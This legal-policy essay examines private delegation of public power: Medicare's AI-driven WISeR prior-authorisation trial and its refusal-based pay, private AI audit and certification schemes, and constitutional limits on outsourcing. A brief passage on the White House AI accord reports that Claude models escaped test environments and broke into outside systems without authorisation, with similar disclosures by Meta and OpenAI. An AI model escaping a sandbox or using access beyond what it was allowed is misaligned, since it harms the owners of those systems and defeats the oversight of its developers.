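The eight questions are a useful yardstick for one federal programme, although Texas law does not govern it. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private technology firms, using AI and their own clinicians, decide whether Medicare will pay for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run until the end of 2031.

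Courthouse News lists the six firms, each of which reviews requests in one state: Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona). All six are health technology companies, not frontier AI developers. Cohere Health has no connection with Cohere, the Canadian company that builds language models. Whether any of the six uses a frontier developer's model in its reviews is not public.

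A doctor in one of the six states can ask the firm for approval before treating a patient. If the firm refuses and the doctor goes ahead, Medicare's regular contractor for the region must reject the bill. If the doctor treats the patient without asking first, the contractor holds the bill until the firm has reviewed it. The US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS had effectively transferred "decision-making authority" from the contractors to the firms, and that doctors' participation was "largely involuntary".

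The firms earn money only when they refuse. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for each refusal that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in the state over the previous year for that treatment and the items normally billed with it, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the rate at which the regular contractors were already rejecting such claims as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the firms don't get credit for savings that would have happened anyway. The quality multiplier runs from 90 to 100 per cent, depending on how the firm scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. When the firm reviews a bill after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would actually have paid.

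If the benchmark is $4,000 and the contractors used to reject one claim in ten, the firm earns $900 for a refusal at full quality marks and $810 with the worst possible score. It earns nothing for an approval and pays for the review either way. Some reports put the firms' share at up to 20 per cent. The difference may be because CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, just before the launch.

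CMS has tried to limit the firms' temptation to refuse requests. A licensed clinician must confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria before the firm can refuse it on medical grounds. A firm gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits. It gets nothing if it later approves the request within 120 days or the doctor wins an appeal. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back.

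These safeguards work only when somebody contests the refusal. If a firm wrongly refuses an injection and the patient doesn't contest it, the firm keeps its $900.

### The eight questions applied to WISeR

A Texas judge would first decide whether the firms hold any law-making power. CMS says they do not, because they apply existing coverage criteria. But the Texas test also covers private bodies that determine the conditions under which existing laws operate, and deciding whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria arguably does that. If the judge found that the firms hold no law-making power, the inquiry would end.

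The government does review the firms, but late. CMS audits them, can withhold their pay and can expel them, which is more control than the Federal Trade Commission has over the racing authority. CMS has used some of these powers. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson 2026) describes letters that it sent to four of the six firms in the first three months. On 6 February it told Genzeon that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days, when the limit was three. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments over an online portal that was a month and a half late. An individual patient is in a worse position. Her doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and speak to one of the firm's clinicians, but to appeal to anyone outside the firm he must first treat her, bill Medicare and have the bill rejected. Many doctors will not want to operate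 on those terms.

Patients and doctors have no say in the firms' decisions, whereas Texas cotton growers voted on their foundation. CMS launched WISeR through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that CMS should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued in February that the notice was only guidance, but GAO rejected that argument.

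The firms' whole job is to apply the law to particular people, which also counts against them. Texas judges worry more about a private body that does this than about one that only writes general rules.

The conflict of interest is the worst part of the arrangement. The quality multiplier cannot offset much of the incentive, because a firm with very low scores loses only a tenth of its pay. CMS pays its regular contractors what their reviews cost, whatever they decide. Medicare uses other private auditors who keep a share of the overpayments they recover, but they review bills Medicare has already paid, after the patient has had the treatment.

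The evidence on results is ambiguous so far. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), which summarises a JAMA study, reports that use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent in the six states relative to others in the first six months, and use of the other targeted treatments by about 20 per cent. Use of treatments outside the programme did not change significantly. CMS wanted roughly this result, but wrongful refusals would produce the same drop, and the study does not show whether patients needed the care they went without. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained from CMS show that two firms refused over 20,000 requests in three months. Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate would be reasonable for treatments that doctors badly overuse, so these figures prove little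 without an independent check of a sample of refusals.

The answers to four of the questions mostly favour the firms. The firms have no criminal powers. The grant covers 13 treatments for six years, although a planning document from June 2025 discusses possibly adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. CMS chose firms that had done similar reviews for other insurers, but Innovaccer warned it about a month before the launch that its software was not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until testing was complete. The standards are detailed, since Medicare publishes national and local criteria for each treatment and CMS tells the firms which documents to look for.

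On this count, a Texas judge could go either way and might well uphold the programme, because it has detailed criteria and active supervision by CMS, which the boll weevil foundation lacked. This seems to be a weakness of the eight-factor test, since good standards and a short time limit can outweigh a payment scheme that rewards one outcome.

*Tumey* does not allow that trade. WISeR differs on the most important fact from the Medicare arrangement that the Court approved in 1982, because a denial now earns the private reviewer money. A patient could also cite the 1972 ruling that a later appeal does not excuse a biased first decision. The government would answer that a firm's refusal is an early administrative check, closer to an investigation than a trial, and that the clinician who signs it may not share in the payment. The outcome would probably depend on how the court classified the review.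 The patient has the better argument, because the regular contractor must follow the firm's refusal. Antitrust law would not help her, because the firms do not compete with her doctor and a federal agency hired them.

Nobody appears to have tested these arguments in court. The known litigation is EFF's public-records suit of March 2026, which has forced CMS to release the firms' contracts, the regular contractors' status reports and its own letters to the firms. CMS was still producing documents in late October, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The suit cannot stop the programme or reverse a refusal.

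Opponents have had more success in Congress but have not ended WISeR. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A month earlier the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS could remove the conflict of interest without Congress by paying the firms for each review, whatever they decide.

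## Private auditors and industry-written standards in AI law

In the WISeR trial, private firms use AI to check doctors. Governments have also begun to rely on private bodies to check AI developers. Most of these schemes produce a report that the developer's board or a public official can act on or ignore. Others attach a legal consequence to what the private body writes, and the limits on delegation mainly apply to those.

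### Six companies and a pledge

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

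The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

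Under the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI, the companies write the standards themselves and have agreed to meet regularly to do so. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

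No official can overrule an auditor or a board under the accord. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord is subject to antitrust law but not to the private nondelegation doctrine, because it grants nobody any public power. Safety standards are usually lawful because they help buyers, but an agreement among rivals to withhold a type of model might count as a restriction on output, and a test that only very rich companies could afford might shut out a start-up. The president's approval would not be a defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that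 federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

The law against deceiving consumers might also make some of the promises legally binding. The FTC has for years brought cases against firms that broke their published privacy policies, and a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned could face a similar case. A company that postponed its board meeting probably could not face one, because the companies said only that they "will aim to" hold it by January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force, so he would be suing companies whose cooperation he is seeking. A competitor could bring its own antitrust suit, but consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act.

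### Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2028, requires some AI developers to undergo outside audits. According to the law firm Cooley, the requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

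Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls, identifies any material departures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

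An unfavorable audit report has no legal effect by itself. The attorney general decides whether to enforce the Act, as in California and New York, whose frontier-model laws do not require audits. The auditor therefore has less power than the racing authority, whose fines bind trainers before any government official reviews them.

The developer writes part of the standard itself. It must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes how it will respond when they are reached, and the Act then requires it to follow that framework. This isn't public power either, because the rules bind only the company that wrote them. But a developer can write an undemanding framework and pass the audit easily. The main protection is publication, which lets outsiders compare companies' thresholds.

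The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act excludes auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but even an auditor with no other tie to the company wants to be hired again. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, suggests how much this matters. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Illinois could copy the central pool without giving auditors any more power. The gain might be smaller for AI, though, because the risk of a catastrophe is harder to remeasure than pollution.

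California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on private AI audits, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how private verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Audits remain voluntary, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, expects more "required or expected audits" to follow. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would rather have the federal government require independent assessments.

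California's laws put the auditors under public control, which is the opposite of delegating public power to them. An auditor that the state refused to register, or removed from its register, would have a stronger claim to a fair hearing than a developer that disliked an assessment, since the developer does not have to buy another.

### The case for private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits in which injured people seek compensation) when customers misused their models. Ball went on to advise the Trump White House on AI.

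He argues that regulating how people use AI is not enough, because only developers can take certain precautions, such as making a model resist attempts to talk it out of its safeguards. He also sees little time to prepare, since he estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year and so reaches many more people, including criminals. The break-ins of 2026 support his claim that regulating use is not enough, since those models got out during the developers' own tests, before any customer had misused anything.

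Ball also argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Several laws defined advanced models by the computing power used in training, and some of these thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. He would regulate companies rather than models. Illinois combines the two approaches, using both a revenue test and a computing-power threshold.

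Private bodies would do better, in his view, because several of them could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, and nobody would have to know in advance which approach was best. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. Developers would join because the protection from lawsuits would be worth more to them than the cost of certification.

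The argument also depends on government being able to tell a good certifier from a lax one, and this is its weakest point. If officials cannot keep up with the models, they may not be able to judge the people who inspect them. They could compare certifiers' records, such as how often certified models caused harm, but that takes time and there are only a handful of frontier developers to draw data from.

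Hadfield (2026) offers a partial remedy in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. She starts from the same problem, that governments know too little about the most advanced models. Private companies protect these models with trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and the people who could answer the government's questions are often not free to do so. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry before offering them in the country. Developers would tell only the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of.

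Registration would not require a model to pass any test. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly stop commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Officials would also learn about the technology from the disclosures, which would better prepare them to supervise private certifiers later.

Hadfield also supports "regulatory markets", in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services, an idea she worked out earlier with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their version, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and companies must buy services from one of these regulators. Ball's proposal would let developers stay out. Requiring participation brings in careless developers, but it also gives private regulators power over companies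 that never agreed to it.

### Capture, and the people who did not opt in

The usual objection to both proposals is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. A developer that can choose its certifier may choose the least demanding one, which gives certifiers a reason to relax their requirements to win customers.

Industry influence over private standards that become law is an old problem. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical cables, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. Many states and cities adopt that code as law. Without breaking the association's rules, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected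 lobbying, so the maker of plastic conduit, which had by then lost years of sales, could win damages under antitrust law.

Defenders of private regulation can fairly reply that companies capture public agencies too. Ball adds that having several bodies avoids relying on a single regulator. But competition among certifiers doesn't help much, because a developer needs only one lax certifier. A better answer is a rule under which every developer a certifier had certified lost its legal protection if that certifier committed misconduct. Developers would then have a reason to avoid cheap and careless certifiers.

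Hadfield and Clark propose that the government, not the industry, set the target. A private regulator whose clients caused too much harm would lose its licence. This suits frequent, measurable harms such as fraud, but it is much less useful against rare catastrophes, because the first clear sign of a bad regulator might be the catastrophe itself.

Besides the risk of capture, Ball's plan has the problem that it is voluntary for developers but not for the people their models harm. Suppose a thief uses a certified model to write a program that empties a shopkeeper's bank account. The shopkeeper might have had a claim against the developer, but she loses it because a private body, probably funded by developers' fees, certified the model. Because she never consented to losing this legal entitlement, certification is an exercise of public power.

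A legislature may limit liability claims itself. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. The constitutional doubt is about letting a private body choose which companies get this protection.

### Standards that count as European law

The European Union already gives legal effect to standards that private bodies write. Its AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on matters including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their members are mostly national standards institutes, and industry experts do much of the drafting.

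Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

For most high-risk systems, the developer checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private testing firm approved by a national authority and paid by the developer. Public authorities can investigate a system and withdraw it from sale, even if its paperwork shows that it complies.

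The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC had no power to delay a statute, but because the legislation depended on their work, their delay had much the same effect.

The EU's rule against excessive delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, delegated a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal to two bodies under Belgian private law, in which steel companies that used scrap took part. These bodies calculated what each firm owed, and the High Authority ordered Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, to pay nearly 55 million lire. The Court of Justice annulled the order.

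The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion over economic policy, since this brings about "an actual transfer of responsibility". The delegated powers must also remain subject to the conditions that bind the institution. The High Authority had to give reasons and answer to the court, so a body acting for it had the same duties. The American subordination test allows a private body to propose policies as long as an agency adopts them, while *Meroni* also limits the delegate's discretion. In 2014 the court relaxed the limit on discretion for a public EU agency, allowing it to ban certain financial trades under detailed conditions. It did not relax the limit for private bodies.

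Whether *Meroni* covers technical standards depends partly on whether they are law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre built on the supplier's crushed stone. The Irish courts had to interpret a European standard for the stone. The Court of Justice accepted the case because a standard of this kind "forms part of EU law", although a private body wrote it. The court relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and publishing the reference. Its advocate general, an independent adviser, had described the system as a controlled delegation of legislative power.

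Standards bodies sell their documents and claim copyright in them. In the 2024 case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the copyright. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal, holding that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that are part of EU law. A job applicant rejected by hiring software can use this ruling to ask what accuracy the standard required, but it gives her no say in setting that requirement.

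The court did not decide in either case whether the system is compatible with *Meroni*. The Commission has a reasonable defence, since it sets the task, checks the result before publishing it, and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. Following the standard is also formally optional. That defence works well for crushed stone, where the drafters mostly settle measurements. It is weaker for AI, because deciding how much error is acceptable in software that sorts job applicants or benefit claims means weighing some people's rights against other people's costs. A company penalised by regulators, or a person harmed by a compliant system, could raise the point in a national court and ask it to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

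Frontier developers' general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act. Until standards exist for these models, developers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta is still subject to the Act and has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

### Information or power

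The table covers the schemes in force or signed, with Ball's proposal for comparison. It omits the Great American AI Act, which is a federal discussion draft, and Virginia's study, because neither has legal force.

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can overrule the checker | Who pays | What the private decision does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 2026 | The companies | Internal team and outside auditor | Only the company's board | The company | Informs the board |
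| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state | Private verification organisations and auditors | State officials and courts | Whoever asks for the audit | Informs the buyer |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Legislature in outline, developer in detail | Auditor whom the developer hires | Attorney general and courts | The developer | Informs the state and the public |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | National authorities and courts | The maker | Creates a presumption of compliance; a refused certificate can block a sale |
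| Ball's proposal, 2025 | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | Government, as their supervisor | Probably the developer | Blocks some injured people's claims |

A federal version of Ball's proposal would be the most open to challenge in the United States, particularly if certificates took effect without an agency's approval. The shopkeeper would be a good plaintiff, since she would have lost money because of the certificate. She would argue that supervising the certifier in general is not the same as controlling its decisions, which is close to the Fifth Circuit's view of the racing authority. Congress could easily meet much of this objection by requiring an agency to approve each certificate. After *Consumers' Research*, even a fairly automatic approval might be enough. In a state such as Texas, judges would also consider the certifier's stake in the outcome, which automatic approval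 would not remove.

The European standards are the next most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they affect legal rights and *Meroni* is an old and settled rule. But striking them down would also disrupt the law on toys, machinery and building materials, which relies on the same system, so judges are more likely to demand closer supervision by the Commission.

A delegation challenge to the Illinois law would probably fail, because the auditor decides nothing. A developer would have a stronger case against the duty to publish an audit summary. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. Illinois could answer that an audit summary is closer to a financial statement than to an opinion about speech.

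Auditors could still gain power over developers even if these laws don't change. If large customers or insurers refused to deal with a developer that lacked a clean audit, a critical report could do as much damage as a fine. A developer that thought the report was wrong would have to sue the auditor for breach of contract or defamation, because there would be no public decision to appeal.

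## Functions that may not be handed over at all

A government can usually satisfy the limits described so far by changing the arrangement, for example by giving an agency the final decision, paying private reviewers a flat fee or inspecting a standard more closely before adopting it. Some laws reserve certain work for the state's own staff, so that, at least on paper, no such change would make it lawful to hand the work over. US federal law calls this work inherently governmental.

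### A ban inside an outsourcing law

The American definition of an inherently governmental function comes from a law that Congress passed to encourage outsourcing, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998. The law began as the Freedom from Government Competition Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). It makes agencies publish yearly lists of the commercial work their own employees do, so that everyone can see what companies might do instead. The lists leave out inherently governmental functions, which the Act defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform them.

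On its own this is nearly circular, so the Act also describes the work. It covers functions that require discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making the government's decisions, including decisions about money and entitlements. Examples include binding the country by contract or regulation, advancing its interests by military action, and significantly affecting a private person's life, liberty or property. The Act excludes routine internal work, such as running a cafeteria, as well as gathering information for officials and giving them "advice, opinions, recommendations, or ideas". The exclusion for advice is very wide when the adviser is an AI model, since almost anything a model produces is a recommendation if an official signs it afterwards.

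In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter meant to help contracting officers apply the definition. Under OFPP (2011), work is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests. The first concerns the nature of the work. Arresting people and sentencing them to prison are exercises of sovereign power, so a contractor may not do them, even under supervision and with no discretion. The second concerns discretion. A contractor may not commit the government to one course of action when others are open, unless existing policies already set the acceptable range and officials oversee the choice.

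OFPP also barred contractors who make no formal decisions from doing work so extensive, or so close to the agency's finished product, "as to effectively preempt" the officials' own judgment. Agencies are supposed to consider whether officials can still reject the contractor's work under their time pressure or working conditions. If they can't, OFPP wrote, government staff may have to do the work themselves.

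The ban does not cover work "closely associated" with governing, such as helping to draft regulations. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must assign enough qualified staff to oversee them, identify their work where people might mistake it for the government's, and deal with conflicts of interest. About 30,000 people sent OFPP the same form letter asking it to extend the ban to this category. The final version did not, but it added combat to the list of reserved functions. OFPP first addressed its policy letter only to civilian departments, even though it banned private combat, and corrected this in February 2012, according to Justia's *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012).

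### What the 2025 rewrite kept

Federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite it in plainer language and to move much of the text that no statute required into optional guidance. The new official text, *FAR Overhaul*, still forbids agencies to use contracts for inherently governmental functions and gives twenty examples of them. The White House budget office can still overrule an agency's classification of a function. Before an agency seeks bids for services, one of its officials must still certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The certificate should focus on how much the contractor's work would restrict the discretion or accountability of the officials who use it.

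*PART 7* (2025), a line-by-line comparison by the law firm Schwabe, shows that two things were removed. The first was a set of rules on competitions between an agency's own staff and private companies for the same work, which had let an official representing the staff protest to the Government Accountability Office. The second was the mention of regulations' content in the list of reserved functions, where "determining the content and application of regulations" became "deciding the application of regulations".

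The missing phrase was probably dropped to tidy the text. Determining agency policy is still on the list, and the FAIR Act still covers binding the United States by regulation. But if a company's model wrote most of a rule, the agency's lawyers could now cite the omission as a minor argument in the rule's defense.

In June 2026 the government proposed a permanent version, which would move the ban from the part of the FAR on planning purchases to the part on service contracts, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new location draws attention to an old limit: the ban applies only to contracts for services, which the proposal defines as contracts whose primary purpose is "obtaining services". An agency that buys access to an AI model might well classify the purchase as software, and if that classification is correct,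 nobody has to certify anything.

### Why courts seldom enforce it

The agency that wants the contract also decides whether the ban applies. The White House budget office can correct the agency, but both answer to the same president. GAO hears protests from companies that bid for federal contracts, but these companies rarely want to prove that the government may not buy what they sell.

OFPP wrote that its letter creates no right enforceable in court. Standing rules also limit who can sue. In *American Federation of Government Employees, Local 1482 v. United States* (2001), federal employees challenged a decision to outsource their own work, and a federal appeals court held that only actual or prospective bidders could bring such a case. A person subject to a contractor's decision is even further from meeting that test. According to the Congressional Research Service, even a ruling that the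 Constitution makes a function inherently governmental would not necessarily stop the executive from contracting it out.

Congress can lift the ban for particular work, as it has for private collectors of some debts owed to the government. Presidents can also change which work the ban covers. Bill Clinton described air traffic control as inherently governmental in a December 2000 executive order, and George W. Bush deleted that description in June 2002, although the controllers' work had not changed.

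The ban on handing over these functions is probably most useful inside an agency, where a cautious lawyer can cite it. Someone harmed by a contractor's decision would do better to rely on the private nondelegation doctrine, which at least allowed horsemen's groups to bring their case in court.

### Constitutions that reserve power to officials

Finland has the clearest rule. Under section 124 of its constitution, in force since 2000, only a public authority may hold a task that involves "significant exercise of public powers". Parliament may by statute give other public administrative tasks to private bodies, if the transfer is necessary for doing the task properly and does not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. A private firm might therefore run a help desk for benefit claimants, but it could not be given the power to detain people.

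Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee does most of the enforcement, by examining bills before they pass. It has treated the right to use force on one's own judgment as a clear example of significant power. Reviewing bills in advance stops a bad transfer before it harms anyone, and no citizen has to prove standing. But a statute that the committee lets through is hard to challenge, because courts may refuse to apply it only when it evidently conflicts with the constitution.

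In 2019 the committee criticised an immigration bill for its piecemeal provisions on automated decisions and called for a general law, which took effect in May 2023. Finnish authorities may now automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already supplied that judgment. The software must follow rules that a person wrote in advance, so an authority can automate simple arithmetic but cannot leave the decision to a model that has learned its own criteria from data.

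Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is more flexible. Under Article 33(4), civil servants with a special duty of loyalty to the state must "as a rule" carry out the regular exercise of sovereign authority. The Federal Constitutional Court explained what the exception allows in January 2012. The state of Hesse had transferred its secure psychiatric hospitals, which hold offenders committed by criminal courts, to limited companies. Staff at one hospital locked a patient in his room after an outburst, and he complained that only civil servants were allowed to do that.

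The court agreed that Article 33(4) applied, since locking someone up is an exercise of sovereign authority regardless of who does it. It also held that saving money alone could not justify an exception. But it accepted the exception in this case because a public body wholly owned the hospital company, and running the secure wards together with ordinary psychiatric hospitals made it easier to recruit and train good staff. It therefore rejected the patient's complaint.

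German courts have been stricter where no statute authorised the transfer. In January 2020 the higher regional court in Frankfurt overturned a €15 parking fine because the city had hired the warden from a private agency and dressed him in a municipal uniform. Frankfurt had no statute to rely on, whereas in the case the patient lost, Hesse's legislature had passed one and could defend it.

Israel's Supreme Court went furthest in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009). In 2004 parliament had authorised one privately run prison for about 800 inmates near Beersheba. The company's staff could search prisoners, use reasonable force and briefly isolate an inmate. State inspectors would monitor the staff, and the state kept the more serious decisions on punishment and release.

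Eight of the nine judges struck down the law before the first prisoner arrived. Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, reasoned that imprisonment takes away more liberty when the jailer is a business seeking profit, because the inmate is then subject to power that serves a private interest as well as the public one. She also thought that holding him for profit offends his dignity. Her opinion did not depend on a prediction that the company would treat inmates badly. She concluded that the savings, which the state estimated at hundreds of millions of shekels over the life of the contract, could not outweigh these harms. Edmond Levy dissented because he thought the court should have waited to see how the prison worked.

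The remedy was complete but expensive. The company had already put up the building, and the state had to compensate it.

The Indian Supreme Court considered a different kind of transfer in *Nandini Sundar v. State of Chhattisgarh* (2011). Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, had armed several thousand young people, mostly from tribal communities, and used them as "special police officers" against Maoist insurgents. The state preferred recruits with five years of schooling. The officers received about two months of training, held temporary appointments and earned 3,000 rupees a month.

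The court held that this violated the right to equality, because the state exposed barely trained recruits to the same dangers as regular police. It also violated the right to life of both the recruits and the villagers they policed. A state may not avoid its duty to provide a properly trained permanent force by arming cheap substitutes. The judges ordered Chhattisgarh to disarm the recruits and stop using them against the insurgents, and ordered the central government to stop paying for them.

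Chhattisgarh's legislature responded within months by passing a law that set up an auxiliary police force and let many of the same people join it. The petitioners argued that this was contempt of court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court closed the case, holding that a legislature does not commit contempt by passing a statute.

Of these four countries, only Israel has a ruling that no improvement could satisfy. Finland's text is equally absolute, but much depends on how the committee reads "significant". Hesse could meet the German objection with good reasons and public ownership. The Indian court mainly objected to poor training and temporary posts, which suggests that it might have accepted well-trained auxiliaries on proper terms.

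### Is a contractor different from an employee?

The Israeli ruling needs a philosophical defence because the prison it stopped had not mistreated anyone. The Israeli legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel offered one in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013).

Some scholars argue that the meaning of some acts depends on who performs them. A fine and a robbery may take the same sum from the same person, but only the fine expresses the community's condemnation. Someone can act in the community's name, they argue, only by putting aside his own view of what should happen and deferring to the community's view. Obeying orders is not enough, because orders cannot cover every situation. A guard who faces something nobody foresaw must still be guided by public judgment, so he has to belong to a continuing practice in which politicians and civil servants work together and the politicians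 can step in at any moment. A contractor is outside that practice. It owes what the contract specifies and relies on its own judgment about anything the contract does not cover. In their view, a private guard's punishment is therefore not the community's punishment, however humane he may be.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, reaches a broader conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020), which draws on Immanuel Kant. People owe one another things such as a share of the cost of public services, but they can reasonably disagree about how much. If one person settles the question for everyone else, she rules them without any right to. A state may settle it because it acts under a mandate from all its citizens and through procedures that represent them. Statutes never answer every question, so whoever applies them decides the rest. When a private contractor does this, people again live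 under someone else's decisions about what they owe, which the state was supposed to end. The government's consent does not solve this, because the authority it is trying to pass on depends on being public.

Cordelli's argument applies to much more than punishment. A private firm that decides whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work is also deciding what other taxpayers owe him.

Alexander Volokh had already made the best reply in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012). He argues that a state is an abstraction that can act only through people it hires. A public prison guard is also a private person who agreed to work for money, and she may care about the public or only about her pension. A contract can bind a company as tightly as terms of employment bind the guard. Volokh treats whether employees behave better than contractors as a question of fact,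 and the answer will vary from one prison to the next.

Volokh is right that being paid a salary does not make someone speak for the public, but a contractor as tightly bound as the one he describes is harder to create than he suggests. A minister can change a public guard's instructions the same day, while changing a contract may take months and cost money. American procurement rules also generally bar agencies from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were their own. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies not to contract work out if keeping control would take that much supervision. So governments usually have more control over their employees than over contractors, though the difference is one of degree.

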